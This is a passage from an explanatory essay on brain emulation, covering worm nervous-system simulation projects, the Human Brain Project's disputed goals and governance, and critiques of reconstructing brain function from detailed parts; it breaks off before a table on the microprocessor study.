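Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When asked for probabilities, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. He put the chance that the problem would prove too hard at 0.16%, and the chance that some event would disrupt neuroscience at 0.04%. He agreed that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, but said that knowing this did not make it go away. When another commenter asked how to judge whether a simulation was complete, he answered that his test was whether it felt satisfying.

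Both dates passed without such a simulation. Dalrymple left the project in 2012, according to the LessWrong review *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), though according to OpenWorm's history of the field, the project ended in October 2013. He had made almost no allowance for the project ending for ordinary reasons, as Nemaload seems to have done. He later wrote that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel it.

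### Too hard, or too neglected?

OpenWorm had little money either. It raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014, and received some computing credits from Amazon and summer stipends for a few students. White gave the project his share of a scientific prize, and Larson announced in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the money would pay for an update to its online worm viewer and for student travel. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation in any species. They add that no single laboratory has all the skills a worm simulation needs, and that grants have tended to support narrow questions. The Human Brain Project had about a billion euros, though its target was far harder.

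The failures before 2020 are therefore weak evidence that the worm cannot be simulated, because nobody had made a well-funded attempt. But researchers also lacked the right tools. A researcher who is trying to simulate the worm wrote in the magazine Asterisk (2025) that for decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach electrodes to it, about three cells at a time. Bright and sensitive calcium indicators, which make active neurons glow, appeared between 2013 and 2015. A set of colour labels that lets researchers recognise almost every neuron in a living worm followed in 2021. A million dollars in 2012 might have helped develop some of these tools sooner, but they were not yet available to buy.

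### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton eventually ran an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had planned, and reported it in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and the colour labels. They held each worm still, but awake, under a microscope. Every 30 seconds they aimed a beam at one neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded.

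Measurements from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting A to B separately from B to A, or 66% of the possible pairs among the 188 neurons in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, directly or through other cells.

The team then asked how well anatomy could have predicted these responses. They built a model from the connectome, with strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene expression and timing from common assumptions, and stimulated its neurons in the same way. They scored the match with R², which in its usual form is:

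R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured response, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average of the measured responses. A perfect model scores 1 and a model that always predicts the average scores 0, but the connectome model scored below 0.

The wiring carried some information. Pairs of neurons for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly, and directly wired pairs were more likely to be functionally connected than distant ones. However, a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection. Randi and colleagues then chose the connection strengths and signs that fitted best, without adding connections. The match improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs could not fully explain the mismatch.

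Signals sent outside synapses also explained part of the mismatch between the worm's anatomy and its neurons' responses. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some related molecules in the normal way. These worms had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not react. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. In a wider search, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only outside synapses.

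The connectome model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, which would make the anatomy look less informative than it is. The engineered worms also moved at a fifth of normal speed or less even when unrestrained, so their signalling may not be typical. But some wired pairs of neurons showed no response, and that finding does not depend on any model. The measured responses were also better than the connectome model at predicting which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms.

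### A simulated worm that finds food

The most complete simulation so far is BAAIWorm, by Zhao and colleagues (2024). Its simulated worm senses the food concentration around it, its neurons respond and drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. It moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The cell shapes and body come partly from OpenWorm, which gives some support to Larson's argument for building a framework early.

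The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the model as covering all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report 136 and list the full network as future work. Ma's team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known chemistry.

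After this tuning, the correlations between model neurons differed from the real ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the tuning aimed at realistic activity, this figure mostly measures fit. Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions disrupted its activity and impaired forward movement, but such drastic damage would probably cripple almost any model. A neuron-by-neuron comparison with the Princeton measurements would be a much harder test. BAAIWorm does not learn, leaves out neuropeptides and reproduces only this one kind of movement.

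Another approach is to ignore the biology and train models on recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues (2024) used the activity of 284 worms to train artificial neural networks that could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the published trend that predicting 180 time steps instead of about 20 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model trained on that much data would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

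### Measuring every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to measure how every neuron's output depends on its inputs. They argue that observing behaviour and undisturbed neural activity is not enough to determine these relationships, so experimenters would have to stimulate each input, and combinations of inputs, while recording all the outputs. The resulting functions, one for each neuron and muscle cell, would run together in a simulated body. To succeed, the model must reproduce the worm's behaviour, and its variability, under a range of conditions and perturbations.

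Testing neurons in combination would take the most time. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs. At the Princeton rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds, trying each pair once would take about 380 hours, and trying each group of three would take more than four years. Experimenters will have to select combinations and pool results from many worms. Haspel and colleagues think pooling will work because the same neurons do largely the same things in different animals, though they list individual variation among the open questions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the plan assumes thousands of hours of experiments and has no public budget.

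In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Boyden and Kording (2025) want to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animals. They write that existing datasets come from different worms, which makes it hard to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour.

### What the worm implies for human brains

Kaufman used the worm to estimate when human emulation might arrive. In 2011 he counted 15 years of work on worm simulation and expected success in another ten. He guessed that a human would require 100 times as much discovery, or 2,500 years, then cut this to 250 because early successes would attract more researchers. He acknowledged huge uncertainties. Still, the worm is easier to study than a human brain in almost every respect, and ten years later no one had successfully simulated it.

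One reply on LessWrong was that progress may not be steady. The Human Genome Project spent most of its effort developing methods and then moved quickly. The *Asterisk* essay similarly argues that earlier worm projects stalled because the measurements they needed were not yet possible. The Princeton atlas supports this, since in 2023 it supplied much of what Nemaload had lacked.

This is a good reason to expect progress on the worm, but a much weaker reason to expect it on the human brain. The new methods depend on light, which currently penetrates about three-quarters of a millimetre into tissue, so researchers can image the whole brain of a worm, a fly or a larval fish, but not that of a human. The essay proposes using small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and other indirect evidence, then applying those rules to brains too large to image. The Princeton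 results suggest that this will require maps of molecules as well as synapses. Drifting neuropeptides may be less of a difficulty in mammals, however. Randi and colleagues point out that they may suit an animal as small as a worm, and that distance might limit their speed and reach in a larger brain.

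## The Human Brain Project: how its goal was set, disputed and changed, 2009–2023

The Human Brain Project had far more money than the worm projects, which ran on volunteers and small grants. The European Union launched it in October 2013, with Henry Markram as director and an announced budget of €1 billion over ten years. Its leaders, funders and scientists disagreed from the start about what the project was for. By the time it closed in September 2023, more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions had worked on it, but it had not simulated a human brain.

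### A prize for a large promise

In 2009 the European Commission began planning a contest for "flagship" research projects, as part of a programme for future and emerging technologies run by the Commission's department for computing and communications. In *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, published in Scientific American, Stefan Theil describes the flagships as industrial policy as much as science. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, told him that politicians wanted to help European industry catch up.

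The call for proposals came in July 2010. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, by the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014), lists scientific vision, benefit to society and the size of the research community among the selection criteria. Theil found that the funders seemed to care less about the project's feasibility than about its economic and political payoff. A jury of 25 experts chose two winners from six finalists. It included at least one neuroscientist, but most members came from other fields. The Commission never released their names, arguing that publicity could harm them. In January 2013, it announced that the winners were the brain project and one on the material graphene.

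A contest on these terms favoured bold proposals. Ebell described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting write-up, everyone would promise a little more, and soon even the scientists were repeating the promises. Miryam Naddaf's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, in Scientific American, quotes the Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who doubts that the project would have won without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Yet Frégnac recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants never expected a fully digital human brain within ten years. He and Laurent disagreed with some of the promises but joined because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again.

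The contest also favoured computing. Destexhe (2021) explains in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that the project merged Markram's Blue Brain with a series of EU-funded collaborations that looked for principles in experimental data, expressed them as equations and built them into brain-inspired computer chips. Frégnac writes that Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier strengthened the information-technology side of the proposal during the last stage of the contest. The agreement they then reached with the Commission put more weight on databases and supercomputers than the winning bid had. Frégnac thinks this was probably meant to satisfy the Commission's computing department and to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments.

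Germany's Bernstein centres and the Gatsby unit in London, both leading groups in computational neuroscience, had withdrawn before the project began, after a conflict with Markram over the research plan in 2011.

### Three people in charge

Markram, Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak formed the project's executive committee. Markram and Frackowiak were professors at EPFL, which coordinated the project and already ran Blue Brain. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given one university and three scientists nearly all the power over such a large public project, when bodies such as the European Space Agency had long experience managing similar ones. Frégnac later conceded that no other European institution with comparable experience had volunteered.

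According to Theil, the committee that reviewed the project in 2015 found serious conflicts of interest. The three executives controlled the board of directors, and through it the division of money among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, had projects that benefited from the board's funding decisions. Markram also sat on every advisory board while reporting to those same boards. Frégnac counts 52 well-paid administrative posts at the project's start and reports an initial estimate of €70–80 million for administration, as much as the whole budget for theoretical neuroscience.

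In spring 2014 the executive committee presented its plan for the second phase, which removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and thought, from the core of the project. The plan also ended research on monkeys and other non-human primates, and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. The 18 lead scientists of the cognitive programme resigned, including their director, Stanislas Dehaene, and their laboratories left. Markram told Naddaf that there had been a dispute over how to fund the parts of the project.

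The loss was scientific as well as financial, because cognitive neuroscience was an important top-down part of the project. It starts from what a brain can do, and researchers need an account of those abilities to test whether a simulated brain works properly.

### The open letter

The Commission received an open letter of protest on 7 July 2014. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported 154 signatures that morning. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* reported almost 400 by the next afternoon, and the total had passed 500 by 10 July. Frégnac and Laurent reported over 750 in September, and the total eventually passed 800.

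The signatories called the project "ill-suited to be the centrepiece of European neuroscience", as Science|Business reported in *Brainstorm* (2014). They wanted independent neuroscientists to review it and an outside committee to steer it. If the Commission refused, they would boycott the project's partnering scheme.

This threat was serious because, under the flagship funding scheme, the Commission expected to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Scientists across Europe were supposed to raise the rest from national agencies and other sources, then apply to have their work accepted as partnering projects. Frégnac and Laurent considered this half "entirely hypothetical" and asked why anyone would bring money and data to a project whose managers set all the terms. Without the partners, the planned databases could remain empty.

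Markram called the criticism "premature" and compared it to the early opposition to the Human Genome Project, according to BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*. In its official reply, which appears in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project expressed sadness at the letter and invited the signatories to talk. Its boards also proposed that the leaders of the 13 subprojects elect the executive committee for terms of up to three years. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had helped to organise the letter, said in Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* that this proposal missed the main failing. He thought the project should represent all its members and neuroscientists in general.

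### Two reviews and a new board

A mediation process followed. Accounts differ on who started it, but the evidence points to the project's board of directors. Theil credits Markram, Research Professional News reports that the Commission requested it, and Naddaf writes that the EU formed the committee. But according to the project's own slides for a meeting of its funders (Human Brain Project, 2015), the board launched the mediation in October 2014. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), an expert evaluation prepared for the Commission, also credits the board, but gives the date as September and adds that several interested parties had asked for mediation. Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the project, also said that the project organised it.

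The Commission had meanwhile asked an anonymous panel to do the project's regular review. In March 2015 the panel called for better decision-making and communication and warned against creating unrealistic expectations, but left the remedies to the mediators, according to Medical Xpress's *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (2015). The project's slides describe this review as positive.

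The board voted to disband the three-person executive on 26 February 2015, before the mediators published their report, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member governing board replaced the executive.

The mediation committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. Its chair was Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, which later took over the project's scientific leadership. In their 53-page report, published in March 2015, all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. They wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" and suffered a "loss of scientific credibility". They also identified financial pressure from reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to become partners.

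Their main scientific advice was to pursue fewer objectives, all of them concrete and achievable in the time available. They wanted the project to restore cognitive neuroscience and open part of its budget to outside researchers. They argued that leaving cognitive scientists out undermined the aim of "integrating and validating multiple approaches" (quoted in the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP). According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they also advised splitting the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, each covering specific elements of the brain's anatomy and function.

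The project accepted the report. In 2015 it selected four new projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience, worth €8 million in total. Ebell said every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. Mainen told Science|Business that the practical effects remained unclear (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*). By that autumn Markram no longer attended internal meetings, and the project's managers had told him not to speak to the press. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016, but other senior posts changed hands several times over the next four years.

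### From a simulated brain to a research platform

The original proposal combined two goals of very different difficulty. According to Pipa and colleagues, it promised a computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram emphasised the harder goal in public, saying the project could simulate a human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. Even after the crisis, the September 2015 slides listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things to develop, and they also described the project as becoming a European research infrastructure.

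Building infrastructure gradually became the project's main goal. The table shows the EU's grants, as the project listed them in 2015, beside the main aims of each phase.

| Years | EU grant | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | €54 million | build six computing platforms, one of them for brain simulation |
| 2016–2018 | €89 million | open the platforms to users and bring back cognitive neuroscience |
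| 2018–2020 | €88 million | combine simulation with the analysis of large datasets |
| 2020–2023 | €150 million | join the platforms into EBRAINS and study brain networks at several scales |

EBRAINS is an online service that gives scientists access to brain atlases, datasets, models, software and supercomputers. A key objective of the project's last phase was to integrate EBRAINS into European and global research and attract outside users, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020).

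The four grants add up to €381 million. In 2018 the EU contributed another €25 million for supercomputing and data storage, which brings the total to €406 million, the figure Naddaf gives for the EU's share. The project received €607 million from all sources. Pipa and colleagues attribute all €607 million to the EU, but that does not fit the list of grants.

In 2015 the project still expected about €500 million from the Commission and €500 million from partners. The EU paid about four-fifths of its planned share, while other sources supplied about €201 million, or two-fifths of theirs. Most of the shortfall was therefore in the non-EU funding, which Frégnac and Laurent had doubted. The boycott may have added to the shortfall, though the mediators' report shows that national agencies also had to be persuaded to contribute funding.

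By the end, the project's scientists had explicitly given up the idea of a complete copy of the brain. In *The coming decade of digital brain research*, Amunts and colleagues (2023) wrote that scientists cannot build one and would have no obvious use for it. They distinguished this from a digital twin, a model of one person's brain built for a specific purpose and fitted to that person's data.

### The atlas, the epilepsy trial and the brain-inspired machines

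The project's best-known product is a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned every slice. They drew boundaries between regions using differences in how the cells were arranged. Because people's brains vary, the atlas combines several brains and gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given region. It now contains more than 200 such maps, and researchers working on it found six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Scientists have combined the atlas with the Allen Institute's data on gene activity to study changes linked to depression. An important part of the atlas, a reconstruction of a single brain at nearly the resolution of individual cells, appeared in 2013, the year the project started, so some of the work began before the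 project did.

The project also used digital twins to plan surgery for epilepsy. When drugs do not stop a patient's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin, if they can find it. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues use brain scans to map the connections between regions of the patient's brain. They simulate the average activity of the neurons in each region and fit this simulation to the patient's data to estimate where the seizures start.

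Jirsa's team launched EPINOV, a clinical trial of the method, in June 2019 and recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals. The trial randomly assigns patients to two groups, and surgeons use the software's results for only one, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*. Jirsa told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that treatment was complete, but that patients count as seizure-free only after a year without seizures.

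At the 2025 EBRAINS summit, the researchers discussed two individual cases and presented results that the summit programme, EBRAINS's *Epinov trial* (2025), still described as preliminary. In one case, reported in EBRAINS's *Simulation*, the model indicated that the surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue, but nobody performed that operation, so the prediction is untested. Comparing the two groups is a much better test because it can show whether more patients become free of seizures when surgeons use the software.

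Even a clear success in this trial would do little to support building a brain from its cells. The model describes whole regions by their average activity and leaves out individual neurons. It is based on The Virtual Brain, a simulation program that dates from 2008, five years before the flagship. Still, the project deserves some of the credit, as Jirsa says he could not have done this work outside EBRAINS.

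The project's neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates features of the brain, were also based on earlier work. BrainScaleS uses fast analogue circuits that physically behave somewhat like neurons, while SpiNNaker connects very large numbers of digital processors. During the project, engineers opened both machines to outside researchers and worked on second versions. In 2021 Frégnac noted the risk that ordinary computers could improve faster than any such specialised machine can be shown to be useful.

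Researchers came closest to the original ambition with a model of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that simulations of this kind need more computing power than most scientists can get, and that linking the smallest scales to behaviour "is still in its early phase".

### The final evaluation and the future of EBRAINS

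Pipa and colleagues nevertheless judged the project a success. They credited it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a lasting community of researchers from different fields. It also exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or gave it data and models.

The evaluators' verdict depends on which goal they applied. They describe the project's objective as building an infrastructure to help scientists collect, share and model data about the brain. The project met that objective, since the infrastructure, EBRAINS, exists and scientists use it. But the evaluators do not measure the results against the goal that had made the project famous, simulating a human brain. The targets they cite are numbers of users and contributions, which are weak evidence of how much anyone has learned from the platform. They acknowledge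 that the human brain is still not fully understood.

Frégnac is harsher. He praises the atlases and the simulations but finds that the main ideas in brain science have hardly changed. He also argues that nobody could have tracked progress consistently, because the project kept revising its objectives and the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases. Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, told Naddaf that he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work, and that the project had not produced one.

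EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions when the project ended, and in 2024 about 1,500 people a month used its human brain atlas. Its funding has been less secure. In 2015 the project had planned for a further EU grant of €100 million for 2023–2025. The Commission rejected an application for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the call that June, and then awarded the full amount to develop the platform from January 2024 until 2026. Under that grant, EBRAINS has also tried to avoid the old disputes over power by issuing a handbook in June 2025, EBRAINS (2025), that sets out who is responsible for what and how the partners make decisions.

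### An economy of promises

In 2021 Frégnac used an idea from social studies of technology, the "economy of promises", to explain why so many people supported a goal that few of them believed in. In such an economy, people justify a project by the results it promises, as if these were guaranteed, instead of by scientific or technical arguments. The size of the flagship prize pushed the finalists to promise more than their rivals. A ten-year deadline persuaded funders that they would live to see the outcome, and a slogan such as "building a digital brain" was vague enough for administrators to reinterpret later. Once the money was committed, everyone involved stood to lose by admitting failure. Frégnac concluded that a project like this is "doomed to succeed", and reported that some of the Commission officials who oversaw the Human Brain Project agreed.

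He also draws on Jur Koksma, who studied Markram's public and scientific statements and called the story in them a "neuromyth". In Koksma's account, Markram promised to reveal the physical nature of the mind and used that promise to justify a new way of doing science.

The contest's incentives explain how the goal arose better than they explain the crisis. The graphene flagship won the same contest and the same prize, but avoided serious controversy. According to Frégnac, it delivered 60 to 70% of the applications it had promised. It had a definite engineering task, finding commercial uses for a known material, and its executive board included the leaders of all its subprojects. The contest's incentives therefore did not make a crisis inevitable, but because the two projects differed in both goal and governance, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

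The project's leaders see its history differently. "When science charts a new course, controversy naturally follows," Markram told Naddaf. He added that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". That is accurate, but many critics objected to organising European neuroscience around one person's vision. Amunts said that a project of this size involves a learning process. In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, she describes the aim as changing how scientists study the brain in an age of digital tools, and considers it achieved. Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, recalled that at the start hardly anyone had believed in using big data and supercomputers to simulate the brain's functions.

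The project's closing statement, Human Brain Project, quotes a 2012 summary of the project's goal, which was to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research, and concludes that the project "has delivered". The quotation is evidence that the leaders did not invent the infrastructure goal after the simulation had failed. But the quotation leaves out the promise of a simulated brain, which helped win the project funding and public attention.

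### How other large science programmes set their goals

Supporters often compared the project to earlier successes. Markram cited the Human Genome Project, and Frackowiak called the flagship "a CERN for the brain", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics answered that these programmes had things the brain project lacked. The table compares them, and two other brain programmes, on whether they had an endpoint outsiders could check, whether a theory guided the work, and who could change its direction.

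| Programme | Testable endpoint | Guiding theory | Who could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | the sequence of human DNA | little needed for sequencing | the US agencies that founded it |
| CERN | results that confirm or refute a prediction | a fundamental theory of physics | a cooperative organisation with experienced managers |
| Allen Institute | published brain atlases | little needed for atlases | the institute, after each ten-year phase |
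| US BRAIN Initiative | new tools, but no single endpoint | no single theory | public agencies, advised by outside experts |
| Human Brain Project | none agreed for the simulated brain | none | three executives until 2015, then a larger board |

The Human Genome Project had a clear task, and most of its difficulties were technical. Anyone could check how much of the sequence was finished. Frégnac points out that the hopes attached to the project, such as explaining the causes of mental illness, proved naive. The project could still succeed because its formal goal was separate from those hopes. While the Human Brain Project's goal was to simulate the brain and thereby understand it, that project could not succeed without achieving the understanding it hoped for.

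At CERN, theorists help to plan experiments before anyone collects data, so physicists know which result would count against a theory. Frégnac and Laurent saw nothing similar in the Human Brain Project, where nobody had stated which biological hypotheses the simulations were supposed to test. A brain programme can do without a theory to test if its product is modest. The Allen Institute, a private research centre in Seattle, for example, set out to build brain atlases and planned in ten-year phases so that it could choose a new focus when the first atlases were done.

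The closest comparison is the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. American neuroscientists complained, much as Europeans did, that it was poorly conceived and would take money from other research. The National Institute of Mental Health, one of the agencies in charge, put the programme on hold. A panel of 15 neuroscientists spent a year defining it, partly through public workshops, and settled on tools for measuring and stimulating brain activity. Many teams then competed for grants through ordinary peer review. John Ngai, the initiative's director, told Naddaf that big science need not aim at a moonshot, "especially when the steps toward major goals are uncertain".

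Like the Human Brain Project, the American initiative had neither a guiding theory nor a single endpoint, but it avoided a comparable crisis. This suggests that letting outsiders reshape a plan early can partly make up for not knowing exactly where the research should lead. The evidence is limited, because the initiative also promised much less and because critics tend to pick successful programmes for such comparisons. The Americans also revised their plan before most of the money was committed, while the Europeans revised theirs after 18 laboratories had left, hundreds of scientists had threatened a boycott, and more than a hundred institutions had already joined a project built around the old goal.

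## Why more detail did not bring understanding: the arguments about method, 2002–2021

Even with better governance, the Human Brain Project's scientists would not have known how to turn detailed knowledge of a brain's parts into an account of how the brain works. Biologists and neuroscientists had been arguing about that problem since before Blue Brain began. Some critics thought the available measurements fit too many different models. Others thought the usual methods of analysis would mislead scientists even with perfect data, or that scientists must study what an animal does before they can work out what the parts of its brain are for.

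### Many circuits, one rhythm

A small example shows how underdetermination arises. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate depends only on its net drive *d*, which is the excitation *e* it receives minus the inhibition *i*:

d = e − i

Neuron A receives excitation of 3 and inhibition of 1, while neuron B receives 5 and 3. Both have a net drive of 2, so they fire at the same rate, and a researcher cannot distinguish them by recording their spikes, however long or precise the recording. If the researcher gives both neurons a drug that blocks inhibition, A's drive rises to 3 and B's to 5, so B fires faster. This result gives the researcher a second equation for the two unknowns, excitation and inhibition.

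Silent neurons cause the same problem. A neuron with excitation of 3 and inhibition of 3 has no net drive, and neither does a neuron that receives no input. Frégnac points out that a comparison based on spikes cannot distinguish a neuron silenced by inhibition from one at rest.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how serious the problem could be in a model of a real circuit. They chose a small group of neurons that drives part of the lobster's stomach. Its cells fire in bursts, always in the same order, and repeat the sequence about every one and a half seconds. The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They also used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the remaining one. The number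 of possible circuits was therefore:

5⁴ × 6³ × 5² × 6 = 20,250,000

The team simulated all of them, which took several months. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

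The surviving circuits had little in common apart from their rhythm. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. For a stricter test, the team picked one circuit with a medium-paced rhythm and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features. They found 633, and among these most of the synapses still varied over the full range.

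The rhythm did rule out almost 98% of the circuits. It also indicated the approximate strength of one synapse, which was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits and is weak in real animals too. The other synapses could vary widely because changes elsewhere in the circuit compensated.

Prinz and colleagues concluded that real animals might also reach the same rhythm with very different circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can establish this and consider the matter unsettled. Their caution is reasonable, because only measurements on animals can show how much lobsters differ. Prinz and colleagues do cite recordings in which the conductance of a given type of ion channel differed severalfold between animals, even in the same identified neuron. Brain simulators have a problem either way, because a modeller who knew only the rhythm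 could not have worked out the strengths of the synapses, even in a circuit with three neurons. A later modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found much the same. In a set of circuits with the same detailed order of bursts, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

The result also casts doubt on the common practice of filling gaps in data with averages, as Blue Brain did for the strengths of connections that nobody had measured. Real circuits are more complicated than the example above, where the average of A and B (excitation of 4 and inhibition of 2) still gives a net drive of 2. If a real circuit's parameters have to balance one another in more complicated ways, the average of two working circuits may not work.

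Modellers have two good replies to underdetermination. They can perturb the circuit, as the drug does in the example. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, researchers inject current into a rhythmic network and infer the strengths of connections between individual neurons from the resulting shift in its timing. Modellers can also estimate the whole range of parameter sets that fit the data, instead of looking for a single best model. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this with machine learning for 31 parameters of the crab's version of the stomach circuit. The estimate shows which parameters the data determine and which need a new experiment, although it does not remove the ambiguity.

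### The biologist and the radio

More measurements of the right kind would reduce underdetermination, but Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, described a problem that more facts seemed to make worse. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, yet he felt that the field understood it less as the facts accumulated. To find out why, he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

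The biologists would begin by buying many identical working radios. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. Eventually a lucky researcher would find that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal object, which the field would name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would then discover that some radios need a graphite object instead, and name it the Really Important Component. The two camps would argue until someone found a switch that determines which object a radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but a biologist could do all these experiments without learning what an aerial is.

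Lazebnik allowed that this approach sometimes works. A burnt-out part looks different from the same part in a working radio, and replacing it will probably fix the fault. But the radio also has tunable parts, and a badly tuned part looks the same and is connected the same way as a well-tuned one. A repairman could still fix the radio, because engineers have a standard language for circuits. Their diagrams give the value of every part and let them recognise familiar modules, such as amplifiers, in a device they have never seen. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a similar quantitative language. Gurushankar and Grover later built their formal definition of reverse engineering on his view that people understand a system when they can fix it.

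The brain simulators had met part of Lazebnik's demand, since Blue Brain's model was fully quantitative, but the model had no equivalent of the engineer's modules. Nobody could identify a group of cells in the simulated cortex as a functional part, the way a repairman can identify the amplifier in a radio.

### The neuroscientist and the microprocessor

A thought experiment cannot show that real methods fail, so Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood completely (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. A simulation built from this map gave the state of every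 transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

Jonas and Kording ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the map did not include the hardware for the controls. The data came from ten simulated seconds of each game starting up.

Computer engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using circuits such as adders and registers (small stores that each hold one number). These circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether each analysis would lead a scientist towards this explanation.

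The first analysis, of the wiring, used an algorithm that neuroscientists use to find cell types in connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three of the chip's registers into several groups. Some groups corresponded to jobs, such as storing a value or reversing a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip computes.

Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The rest made no difference. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Some were necessary for only one game because no other game happened to need their circuits while starting up. A neuroscientist with comparable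 results from a brain might wrongly conclude that certain cells are specialized for Donkey Kong. The pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

For the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. The table shows what they found.
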